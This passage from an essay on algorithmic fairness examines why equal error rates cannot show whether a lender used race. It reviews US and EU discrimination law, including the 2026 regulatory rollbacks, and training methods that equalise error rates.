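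This is the same formula as in scenario II, so all three factors match and the proof is complete.

The original has exp(2yr) where this derivation has exp(yr). The extra 2 is a mistake, but it doesn't affect the conclusion because it appears on both sides of the comparison. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017), which Hardt also co-wrote, gives a version of the proof with the correct formula.

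The result, Proposition 6.1 in the original paper, also states that both scores are the best of their kind. For R*, this follows from the formula, because a higher R* always means a higher chance of repaying and the group adds nothing once R* is known. For R̃, it is easiest to see in scenario I, where records have the same distribution in both groups given the outcome, so the groups share one ROC curve. A higher record always makes repayment more likely, so no other use of the record can beat that curve, and a single threshold puts both groups at its best point. In scenario II, the lender can use R* and A to reach exactly the same set of error rates, so R̃ is the best there too.

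### What a threshold of zero does

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score is above 0. Both scenarios then produce these figures:

| | R* | R̃ |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group 1 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| True positive rate, group 2 | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| False positive rate, group 1 | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| False positive rate, group 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 84.1% |

R̃ satisfies equalised odds but lowers accuracy by about 8 points. In scenario I, the lender implements R̃ by applying one cutoff to everyone's financial record. In scenario II, it requires an income above +1 from group 1 but only above −1 from group 2. The chance of repaying is 88% at an income of +1 and 12% at −1, so the lender refuses some people in group 1 who are very likely to repay and approves some in group 2 who are very likely to default.

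Moving from R* to R̃ takes loans away from 16% of group 1 and gives loans to another 16% of group 2. About three-quarters of the people who lose a loan would have repaid, and about three-quarters of those who gain one will default. These outcomes are the same in both scenarios, but they happen because the lender has started to take account of race in scenario II and because it has stopped doing so in scenario I.

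Other statistical tests do not help, because they also give the same result in both scenarios. For example, an investigator could check whether people with the same score are equally likely to repay in each group, a test closely related to calibration. R* passes this test in both scenarios and R̃ fails it in both. Hardt and colleagues point out that passing can be a sign that the lender has used the attribute to predict as accurately as possible, which is what happens in scenario I. In scenario II, R* passes without using the attribute.

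### Would recording the features help?

Even a dataset that includes the features may not settle the matter. Suppose an investigator obtains the lender's whole spreadsheet. Besides A and Y, it has two unlabelled columns, and in every row the second equals the first plus A. For the first applicant, the columns contain −0.5 and 0.5.

In scenario I, the lender measured −0.5, a financial record, and computed 0.5 by adding A. In scenario II, the lender measured 0.5, an income, and computed −0.5 by subtracting A. Because X2 equals X3 − A, the spreadsheet fits both scenarios equally well. Adding more rows would not help, because every row has the same ambiguity.

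Hardt and colleagues conclude that the features are of little use unless the investigator attaches meaning to them or makes causal assumptions. In practice, columns usually have labels. If the second column is called "annual income" and the figures match applicants' payslips, the lender evidently measured income. This good evidence comes from the label and the payslips rather than from any statistical pattern in the spreadsheet. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can learn from the joint distribution alone, and the limit does not apply to an investigator who can examine the lender's code and inputs.

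### Does the result rest on a coincidence?

One objection is that the numbers had to be chosen very carefully. In the joint distribution, R̃ is independent of group among people with the same outcome, and the outcome is independent of group among people with the same R*. Scenario I explains only the first independence, because the record depends only on the outcome. Scenario II explains only the second, because the outcome depends only on income. In each scenario, the other independence seems to require effects that cancel by coincidence.

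Researchers who infer causes from data often rule out such luck by assuming "faithfulness", which means that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not because separate effects happen to cancel. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) gives an example of a violation. One variable raises another by six units through one intermediate variable and lowers it by six through a second, so the two look unrelated. If we assumed faithfulness for every variable in the spreadsheet, including the scores, we would have to reject both scenarios.

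Kilbertus and colleagues accept that the two scenarios violate faithfulness, but reply that such violations arise naturally when people design predictors. An optimal score already uses everything A can reveal about Y. If it did not, the lender could improve it by taking more account of A. The outcome is therefore unrelated to group among people with the same R*, whatever the numbers are. Likewise, R̃ is unrelated to group among people with the same outcome because the lender built it to be. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), makes the underlying point that the decision-maker chooses a predictor's formula, which is not a law of nature.

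This reply is convincing. Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about natural processes, where exact cancellation would be surprising, but a designer can aim for it. Baer and colleagues, who are critical of equalised odds, also say that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone has constructed the variables to produce it.

In one direction, the match does not depend on the particular numbers at all. In any version of scenario I, Bayes' rule gives

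log-odds of repaying, given A and X2 = log-odds of repaying in the group + a term that depends only on X2

In log-odds, the most accurate score is therefore a race-neutral score plus a constant for each group, whatever the repayment rates or the kind of noise. We can construct a matching scenario II by imagining an income that has the same distribution as this score in each group and the same relation to repayment. So for every lender that adds race to a financial record, there is a possible lender that uses only income and has identical statistics.

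In an arbitrary version of scenario II, however, subtracting a constant from each group's income will usually not equalise the error rates. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their example is special because the lender can correct R* without drawing lots. Tang and Zhang show that whether a useful fixed rule can satisfy equalised odds depends on the distribution, even when the attribute, the feature and the outcome each have only two values. In one of their cases, a lender can satisfy it by approving people exactly when the feature and the attribute have the same value, but in another, no useful fixed rule satisfies it.

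However, an investigator normally sees only the score that the lender uses. If that score satisfies equalised odds, it is related to group only through the outcome, just as a feature like X2 is. Its statistics are therefore consistent with a lender that measured a race-neutral feature and did nothing else, even if the lender really obtained the score by adjusting incomes by race.

### Does scenario II discredit equalised odds?

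Baer and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from examples like these. They think scenario II is typical and shows that equalised odds is "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion".

In their loan example, race affects an applicant's credit rating, and the rating affects repayment. The interest rate on the loan also affects repayment but is unrelated to race. A score based only on the credit rating violates equalised odds, as X3 does in scenario II. More surprisingly, a score based only on the interest rate does too.

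As an extreme case, suppose people repay exactly when they have a good credit rating or a low interest rate. Everyone in group 1 has a good rating and nobody in group 2 does, while half of each group has a low rate. Everyone in group 1 then repays, but only half of them have a low rate. In group 2, only people with a low rate repay. A rule that approves people with low rates therefore has a true positive rate of 50% in group 1 and 100% in group 2, although interest rates are unrelated to race.

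To satisfy equalised odds in the loan example, the lender has to make the score depend explicitly on race. If credit ratings vary more in one group than in the other, the lender also has to add random noise to its predictions for the group it can predict better. Baer and colleagues compare this to "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a society that enforces equality by handicapping talented people.

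They agree that equalised odds works well when features depend on the outcome, as in scenario I. Their example is an advertisement for programming jobs. Programmers of both sexes are equally likely to visit Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network, while visits to Pinterest, an image-sharing site, reveal only a person's sex. Equalised odds lets the advertiser use Stack Exchange visits but not Pinterest visits, which seems right. But they doubt that such cases are common, because lenders and advertisers usually predict the future from features that already exist. Even here, the advertiser would probably record who clicks on the advertisement, not who is a programmer. Stack Exchange visits depend on being a programmer, so they would no longer satisfy equalised odds exactly.

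The failure can be large. Suppose that in scenario I the financial record depends on whether a person is reliable, and that the recorded outcome matches reliability 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0 on the record, the lender approves 83% of the recorded repayers in group 1 but 53% of those in group 2. It approves 47% of the recorded defaulters in group 1 and 17% in group 2. To equalise these rates, the lender would have to adjust for race, just as in scenario II.

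Baer and colleagues are therefore probably right that satisfying equalised odds usually means using the attribute in some way. Whether this makes equalised odds a bad criterion depends on whether the lender is entitled to make full use of income differences between the groups. Their argument assumes the lender is, because income predicts repayment equally well for everyone. Someone who thinks the income gap is itself unjust might welcome the adjustment.

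Their suggested replacement, "parity by signal", has the same problem. It requires a score to be unrelated to group among people with the same true chance of repaying. They concede that nobody knows this chance in practice, but even if we knew it, R* would pass and R̃ would fail in both scenarios. So in scenario I, the score that adds points for race would pass and the one that ignores race would fail.

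### Predictive affirmative action

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that R̃ adjusts for group membership in scenario II. They call this a kind of "predictive affirmative action" and defend it on the ground that R* exaggerates the difference between the groups. With a threshold of 0, R* approves 92% of group 1 and 8% of group 2, although 88% and 12% respectively would repay. Its correlation with A is 0.83, compared with 0.76 for Y. The exaggeration arises because the lender is uncertain about individuals. Repayers in group 2 have lower incomes than repayers in group 1, so half of the repayers in group 2 fall below the threshold and are refused loans because the lender cannot recognise them as repayers.

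R̃ shifts this "burden of uncertainty" to the lender, but it does much more than undo the exaggeration. It approves 76% of group 1 and 24% of group 2, which reduces the gap in approval rates from 84 points to 52. A reduction to 76 points would have been enough to match the gap in repayment rates. The incentive R̃ gives the lender to collect better data is therefore a stronger argument for it than the correction of a distortion.

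The theorem is one reason Hardt and colleagues treat error rates as a measure of possible unfairness and not as proof either way. They think someone who knows the field must then investigate. Their framework uses only statistics, partly because going further requires judgements about individual features, which they wanted to avoid.

### Which score is the fair one?

*State of the Art in Fair ML* (Baumann and Rumberger, 2018) retells the two scenarios as a story about a company that wants to show job advertisements to software engineers. In the first scenario, sex, the protected attribute, affects whether someone is a software engineer, and engineers tend to use Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. The company also knows who plays the mobile game Candy Crush, which is a weak proxy for sex. The most accurate predictor uses both Stack Overflow and Candy Crush, while the equalised-odds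 predictor uses only Stack Overflow. In the second scenario, sex affects whether someone studied computer science, which in turn affects whether they become an engineer. The most accurate predictor uses only the degree, while the equalised-odds predictor must also use the person's sex.

This version conveys the idea well, but it is not an exact instance of the theorem. The most accurate score can take only two values if it is based on whether someone has a degree, but four if it is based on Stack Overflow and Candy Crush, so the two distributions would not match. An exact version would need a finer measure of training than a degree, and the company would have to know people's sex instead of guessing it from Candy Crush.

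Baumann and Rumberger derive a dilemma from the two scenarios. We have to accept either that a fair score can use a stand-in for sex, as the most accurate score does in the first scenario, or that it can use sex itself, as the equalised-odds score does in the second. They add that this is a particular problem where the law forbids using the attribute, because nobody can tell from error rates whether a company has used it.

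The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants to judge a score by its statistics alone. Someone willing to look further can answer differently in the two scenarios, for example by always preferring the score that does not use the attribute, which is R̃ in scenario I and R* in scenario II. This position is coherent, but we can apply it only if we know which scenario we are in. Kilbertus and colleagues later based a causal definition of discrimination on this difference, and proved that we cannot in general determine from statistics alone whether a predictor meets it.

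## What the law forbids when it forbids use

US discrimination law separates the reason for a decision from its results. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. Equalised odds concerns only results, so it cannot establish whether disparate treatment occurred. In scenarios I and II, for example, the lender's reasons differ but every recorded figure is the same.

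### Wrongly cleared and wrongly condemned

Suppose an auditor takes equal error rates as proof that a lender ignored race, and unequal rates as proof that it used race. The auditor would be wrong about two of these four lenders from the earlier examples:

| | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | Rule two: a different income cutoff for each group (wrongly cleared) | The maximum-profit rule for credit scores: a different cutoff for each racial group |
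| Does not use the attribute | Rule one: approval for anyone with a good repayment record | The race-blind rule for credit scores: one cutoff for everyone (wrongly condemned) |

The race-blind lender may still be liable for disparate impact, but that is a different charge with different defences.

Courts accept statistics as evidence of a discriminatory reason, though they usually want other evidence too. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court found that a trucking company had kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. Almost all of those drivers were white, and witnesses described more than 40 specific incidents of discrimination.

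The Court used a more direct test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Under that test, an employer discriminates because of sex if changing the employee's sex would have led to a different decision. Rule two fails this kind of test because it would have approved the middle-income applicants in group 1 if they had belonged to group 2.

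Accurate statistics are not a defence either. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a pension plan made women contribute about 15% more than men because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Court held that the plan discriminated against individual women, many of whom would not outlive the average man. By the same reasoning, the lender could not excuse adding points for race in scenario I by showing that this makes its score more accurate.

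### Different cutoffs in US law

The US provision that most directly addresses group-specific cutoffs, such as those Hardt and colleagues proposed, is in employment law. In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported some aptitude scores to employers as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group, so two applicants with the same number of correct answers could get different scores. Congress ended this practice, known as race-norming, by amending Title VII in 1991. Employers may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, by Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, points out that this applies even when the employer's purpose is affirmative action.

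The main statute for loans is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. A lender may not take a prohibited basis, such as race or sex, into account in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it as long as applicants aged 62 or over do not lose points for their age.

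In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had tried to avoid a disparate impact. New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion, and the city discarded the results because it feared a lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and won by five votes to four. The Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, and would have been lawful only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would lose a disparate impact case. The majority reasoned that since an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not discard the test for the same reason. But it added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race.

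In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Both universities treated race as one consideration among many, without a separate cutoff for each race. The Court still found that they had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and Title VI, the civil rights law for institutions that receive federal money. A formula that moves a threshold by race would be easier to challenge than either programme. The ruling does not directly govern private lenders, although Justice Gorsuch argued in a concurring opinion that the similar wording of Title VII, the employment discrimination law, should have the same meaning. The Court did not rule out race-based remedies for specific, identified past discrimination.

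Someone who loses a loan or a job because of an adjustment can sue, whichever group they belong to. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Outcome statistics matter most in disparate impact cases, but even there the law has never required equal error rates. Agencies have usually started with selection rates. Under the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is evidence of adverse impact. The lender with 400 applicants approves 65% of group 1 and 45% of group 2, a ratio of 69%. Its decisions satisfy equalised odds exactly but would fail this rule of thumb if the guidelines covered loans.

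The lender could then argue that its rule serves a legitimate business need, and the claimant could reply that a less harmful rule would meet that need just as well. Error rates are relevant here because a lender that turns down many more applicants who would have repaid in one group than in the other is more open to the argument that a better predictor exists.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. For credit, the main result is a rule that the CFPB issued on 22 April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July. According to the bureau's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact, and stated that ECOA does not recognise this kind of liability.

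The new official interpretation, as quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, still prohibits neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A lender that uses postcodes because they predict default is therefore in a different position from one that uses them to keep out Black applicants, even if both make the same decisions.

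The bureau bases its argument on the text of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) summarises the bureau's conclusion that these words do not refer to the effects of an action. NCLC, a consumer law group whose lawyers are suing over the rule, replies that Congress modelled the statute on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. It adds that Congress amended ECOA several times over the following decades without changing the effects test.

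The history favours NCLC, but the bureau has a reasonable point about the text. When the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in housing law in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), it relied partly on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", and ECOA has no similar phrase. The Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

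Two lawsuits may provide an answer. The National Fair Housing Alliance is asking a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another case in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, NCLC announcement).

Other departments have made similar changes:

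- The Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact provisions in its Title VI regulations in December 2025, according to NAA's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, from a landlords' trade association.
- The Education Department followed in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.
- The health department has also issued a final rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.
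- The housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its own disparate impact regulations. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) traces them to a 2013 rule that also set out who has to prove what.

An agency can withdraw its regulations and stop bringing cases, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Disparate impact claims remain available for mortgages under *Inclusive Communities*, and for employment because Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. State law now matters more. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

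For a company that offers credit cards or car loans, the retreat removes much of the federal pressure to reduce differences between groups. It also weakens a possible defence. Under *Ricci*, an employer could justify a race-conscious step by showing strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A lender making the same argument would now have to cite disparate impact liability under ECOA, which the bureau says does not exist. The ban on disparate treatment remains, so federal law now puts more weight on whether a system used race and less on differences in results.

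Lenders in some states face legal pressure both to reduce disparate impact and to avoid using race. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports on a lawsuit filed in September. The rule covers underwriting standards such as credit history and minimum income. According to the complaint, in housing and home lending it requires a lender to prove that no less discriminatory practice would have achieved its goal. The association argues that the surest way to comply is to take race into account, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote.

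The association is right that some adjustments require using race. In the credit-score data, no single cutoff gives every group equal error rates. But a disparate impact rule does not require equal error rates, and a lender can often reduce a disparity by dropping a poor criterion or collecting better data. Whether the New Jersey rule leaves enough room for such changes depends on its details, not on the general conflict.

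### Can a group-specific threshold be lawful?

The argument against group-specific thresholds is that they classify people by race on their face. If a lender approves scores above 620 in one group and above 580 in the other, an applicant with a score of 600 gets a loan or not depending on race. The lender may be trying to equalise error rates, but *Ricci* and *Manhart* suggest that a benign or rational aim does not change how a rule classifies people. The 1991 amendment expressly forbids such thresholds in employment tests.

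Lenders used to have a partial way round this. ECOA allows special-purpose credit programmes, which can limit eligibility by race or sex in order to lend to people who would otherwise probably be refused. A bank could in effect use a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group. But these programmes covered only extra approvals, and rule two would not have qualified because it only adds refusals to the original rule.

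The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who is eligible. In June the bureau also rescinded its six-year-old guidance on these programmes (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). According to NCLC, the requirements for programmes run by non-profit organisations have not changed.

Several legal scholars argue that the law leaves more room than this. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), distinguishes using race to set the standard people must meet from using it to interpret other information about them. Suppose frequent changes of address predict default in one group but not in the other. A model given each applicant's group can ignore address changes in the group where they don't predict default, which may make predictions more accurate for both groups. Hellman thinks the law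 permits some such uses, and that they can reduce unequal error rates.

But this use of race also fails the test in *Bostock*, since an applicant who has moved often may still get a different decision because of race. Hellman can answer that the model applies the same standard to every group. That is a real moral difference, but it does not help a lender that wants separate thresholds, which hold the groups to different standards. Her answer is also in tension with *Students for Fair Admissions*, which the Court decided three years after she wrote.

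The closest case concerns sex and the COMPAS risk score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge had violated his right to due process by consulting a score that took gender into account. Men reoffend more often than women, and the court accepted that including gender made the score more accurate. This gives Hellman some support, but Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, the court doubted that gender had affected his sentence, and US courts judge classifications by race more strictly than those by sex.

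Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that people too readily describe any attention to race as affirmative action. A developer who compares error rates by race, finds that a feature leads to errors about Black applicants, and removes it has looked at race but has not given anyone a preference. Kim sees such steps as ordinary ways of avoiding discrimination that need no special justification. The argument is persuasive for changes that leave one rule for everyone, but it gives little support to a permanent group-specific threshold, where each person's race helps determine their result.

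Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) accepts the label "affirmative action" and argues that Title VII allows some voluntary forms of it. In the leading case, *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a California county's promotion of a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. The county was following a plan to correct a severe imbalance, as women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs.

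*Johnson* is a weak precedent for setting different thresholds by group. The agency had not lowered the cutoff for women, since everyone who scored above 70 was eligible, and its managers had weighed several factors about each person. A formula that sets a different cutoff for each group involves no such individual judgment. Congress also banned different cutoffs four years after the decision. Bent argues that the ban should not extend to fairness constraints in the design of an algorithm. This argument has some merit for constraints applied during training, because there is no earlier score to alter, but an adjustment after training does alter an existing score.

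In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were pessimistic about university admissions law, which already rejected fixed numerical weights for race, and looked instead to government contracting cases. Since *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989), a public body has been able to use numerical preferences if it shows that it took part in specific past discrimination and keeps the remedy proportionate. On this view, an agency whose own conduct had lowered a group's scores could correct them by that amount.

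*Students for Fair Admissions* kept this exception, so Ho and Xiang's argument has probably survived the decision better than the others. But it justifies a different adjustment from the one equalised odds requires. An agency would have to estimate how much of the difference it had caused and correct only that part, whereas the equalised-odds threshold depends on the error rates, regardless of who caused the difference. Private lenders cannot easily use the argument because it rests on constitutional rules for public bodies.

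No US court appears to have decided whether an organisation may use group-specific thresholds to equalise a predictor's error rates. Given the statutes and recent rulings, a company that set such thresholds by race in lending or hiring would very likely lose if sued.

### Does training-only use count?

On the face of it, training-only use is not disparate treatment, because changing an applicant's recorded race would not change the decision.

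*Ricci* offers some support, since the Court distinguished designing a fair test from revising its results. So does a case about Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, which replaced its entrance exam with a system that reserved places for the best students at each middle school. The school board wanted more diversity, and the share of offers that went to Asian American applicants fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review it the following year. A court could see an important difference, however, because the admissions officers did not know any applicant's race and nobody had used a computer to tune the criteria against individual racial data.

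Lohaus and colleagues argue that training-only methods amount to disparate treatment and are probably unlawful in many US settings. They compare a network trained under a fairness penalty with one that explicitly predicts each person's sex and shifts the score accordingly. Because the two make very similar decisions, they argue, the law should treat them alike. This argument is stronger than one based on error rates because it rests on similar decisions about the same individuals. It applies mainly to neural networks trained for demographic parity, and they do not expect the same result for every fairness method.

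However, similar decisions do not prove similar reasons. A lender might reach the same decisions by giving more weight to payment history and less to wealth, without inferring anyone's group. Examining a model's code, training and internal workings can help establish whether it has reconstructed the attribute.

The lender's purpose is harder to deny. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a government that adopts a neutral rule acts with a discriminatory purpose if it chooses the rule "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effects on a group. A developer who penalises differences between groups chooses the model partly because of its effects on them. Kim would reply that removing a disadvantage is not the same as imposing one. But the CFPB's new interpretation covers neutral criteria that function as proxies and that a lender designed with the intention of either advantaging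 or disadvantaging people. A regulator could apply that interpretation to a model trained to approve more members of one group if the model's features served as proxies for race.

No court appears to have ruled on this either. Using race only in training is safer than setting a different threshold for each group, and it is safest when race is used only to choose between models that the lender would be willing to defend on other grounds. A lender that keeps the more accurate model on record, measures the loss of accuracy and accepts it solely to change the racial figures has created much of the evidence a claimant would need.

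### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law has a similar division. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender can therefore justify a neutral score that disadvantages a group, but it can defend direct discrimination only under specific exceptions. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality covers goods and services offered to the public, including loans, so a cutoff that differs by ethnic origin is direct discrimination unless an exception applies.

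Using a proxy instead of a protected attribute can still be direct discrimination. An electricity company in Bulgaria fixed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though the policy applied to everyone in the district. As in the United States, a court could not determine the reason from the result alone.

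The main exception is positive action, which allows measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected ground. Germany's equal treatment act has such a provision, and Baumann and Rumberger note that the unequal treatment must be appropriate to this purpose. Lohaus and colleagues say that EU law gives more latitude than US law for correcting indirect discrimination. The case law on women in public employment shows how much:

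- In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted such priority because the employer still had to consider reasons specific to an individual man.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man.

A group-specific threshold looks most like the Swedish rule, because it automatically selects some people with lower scores. A defender of equalised odds could reasonably object that a score is only an uncertain estimate of a qualification, and that a repayer with a low score is just as creditworthy as one with a high score. However, the lender can't tell which low-scoring applicants are repayers, and the Court has not considered an adjustment for unequal error rates. EU law is more open than US law to the aim of the adjustment, but probably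 not to a purely automatic version of it.

The leading ruling on statistical prediction is *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive let member states allow insurers to charge women and men different premiums if accurate actuarial data supported the difference. A Belgian consumer association challenged this exception, and the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, because an exception without a time limit conflicted with the directive's goal of equal treatment. As in *Manhart*, accurate averages did not justify the practice. In guidelines on the ruling, the European Commission said that insurers could still use factors correlated with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if these were true risk factors in their own right. This resembles scenario II, where income predicts repayment by itself, and both cases require knowing why a feature is predictive.

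### Needing the attribute in order to check

Calculating error rates by race requires knowing, or guessing, people's race. Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking. Mortgage lenders are an exception, because federal law requires them to record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex for monitoring. A car lender has no such record, so it could fully obey the ban on using race and still be unable to fill in the table of 400 applicants.

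Regulation B allows a lender to collect this information for a self-test of its compliance. It also protects some results from disclosure, as long as the lender takes corrective action when it finds a likely violation. The lender may not use the information to decide who gets a loan. It can therefore audit its decisions for equalised odds, but cannot make the usual adjustment to achieve them. NCLC reports that the April 2026 rule did not change the provisions on what lenders may ask.

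Another rule reduced the data available for outside checks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to report on their loans to small businesses, including those owned by women or minorities. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB removed loan prices, reasons for refusal, and detailed racial and ethnic categories from the required data. It said the changes would cut compliance costs that might make credit scarcer. They also make it harder for outsiders to find out why two businesses got different answers.

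In the EU, the obstacle is data protection law. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Baumann and Rumberger describe the list as essentially the same as the groups that German equality law protects, but Article 9 omits sex and age. A European lender can therefore check for unequal treatment of women much more easily than for unequal treatment of an ethnic minority.

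The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a further exception for detecting and correcting bias. At first it covered only providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring of individuals. The provider had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

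The EU widened this exception in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect in late July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the exception now covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The Commission had proposed to require only that the processing be necessary, but Parliament and the member states restored the test of "strict necessity". The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in January. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) otherwise leaves the General Data Protection Regulation in force.

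A lender can now rely on the exception to measure error rates by ethnic origin, and probably to retrain a model if those rates are unequal. The exception is a poor basis for group-specific thresholds, because they require each applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the lender uses the model. That is hard to reconcile with strict necessity or with the original duty to delete the data after the correction. The exception also removes only the data protection obstacle, so the lender would still have to justify different thresholds under equality law.

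## Equal error rates without the attribute at decision time

A lender that is not allowed to use an applicant's race in its decisions can use race only during training. It trains the model to have similar error rates across racial groups on past cases where it knows people's race, then runs the model on new applicants without race as an input.

### How training can equalise error rates

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction loss on past cases. Regularised training adds a penalty for inequality. A version that Lohaus and colleagues tested aims at equal approval rates:

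total loss = prediction loss + λ × (average score in group 1 − average score in group 2)²

The lender chooses λ, and a higher value gives more equality and usually less accuracy. For equalised odds, the lender needs two such penalties, one that compares the groups' repayers and one that compares their defaulters. The penalties compare average scores instead of approval rates because a slight change to the model usually alters no decisions, so the training algorithm couldn't use approval rates to determine how to adjust the model. Two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates, so the lender has to check the finished model's decisions.

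Constrained training limits inequality directly instead of adding a penalty for it. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) expresses equalised odds as a set of equations: among people with the same outcome, each group's approval rate must equal the overall rate for that outcome. A common algorithm for such constraints, known as "reductions", trains a series of models, reweighting past cases according to how unequal the earlier models were. It then chooses one of the models at random for each decision. The lender has left race out of the inputs, but its decisions may again depend partly on chance.

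In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the attribute from the first network's internal state, and the first network is trained to make this difficult. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) say in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that careful design can give good results, but that training two opposed networks can be unstable.

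### Why a district can replace a group

All these methods depend on what the remaining inputs reveal about group membership. Suppose the lender with 400 applicants uses only their income bands. Requiring equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates gives two equations for the three bands' chances of approval, and with these applicants the equations hold only if all three chances are equal. The lender's most accurate option is then to approve everyone, which is the right decision for 60% of applicants.

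Now suppose the lender also knows where people live. 90% of group 1 lives in district 1 and 90% of group 2 lives in district 2. Once we know someone's group, their district tells us nothing more about their income or whether they will repay. The most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds is then:

| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Approve 92%, chosen at random | Approve |
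| Middle income | Refuse | Approve |
| Low income | Refuse | Approve 6%, chosen at random |

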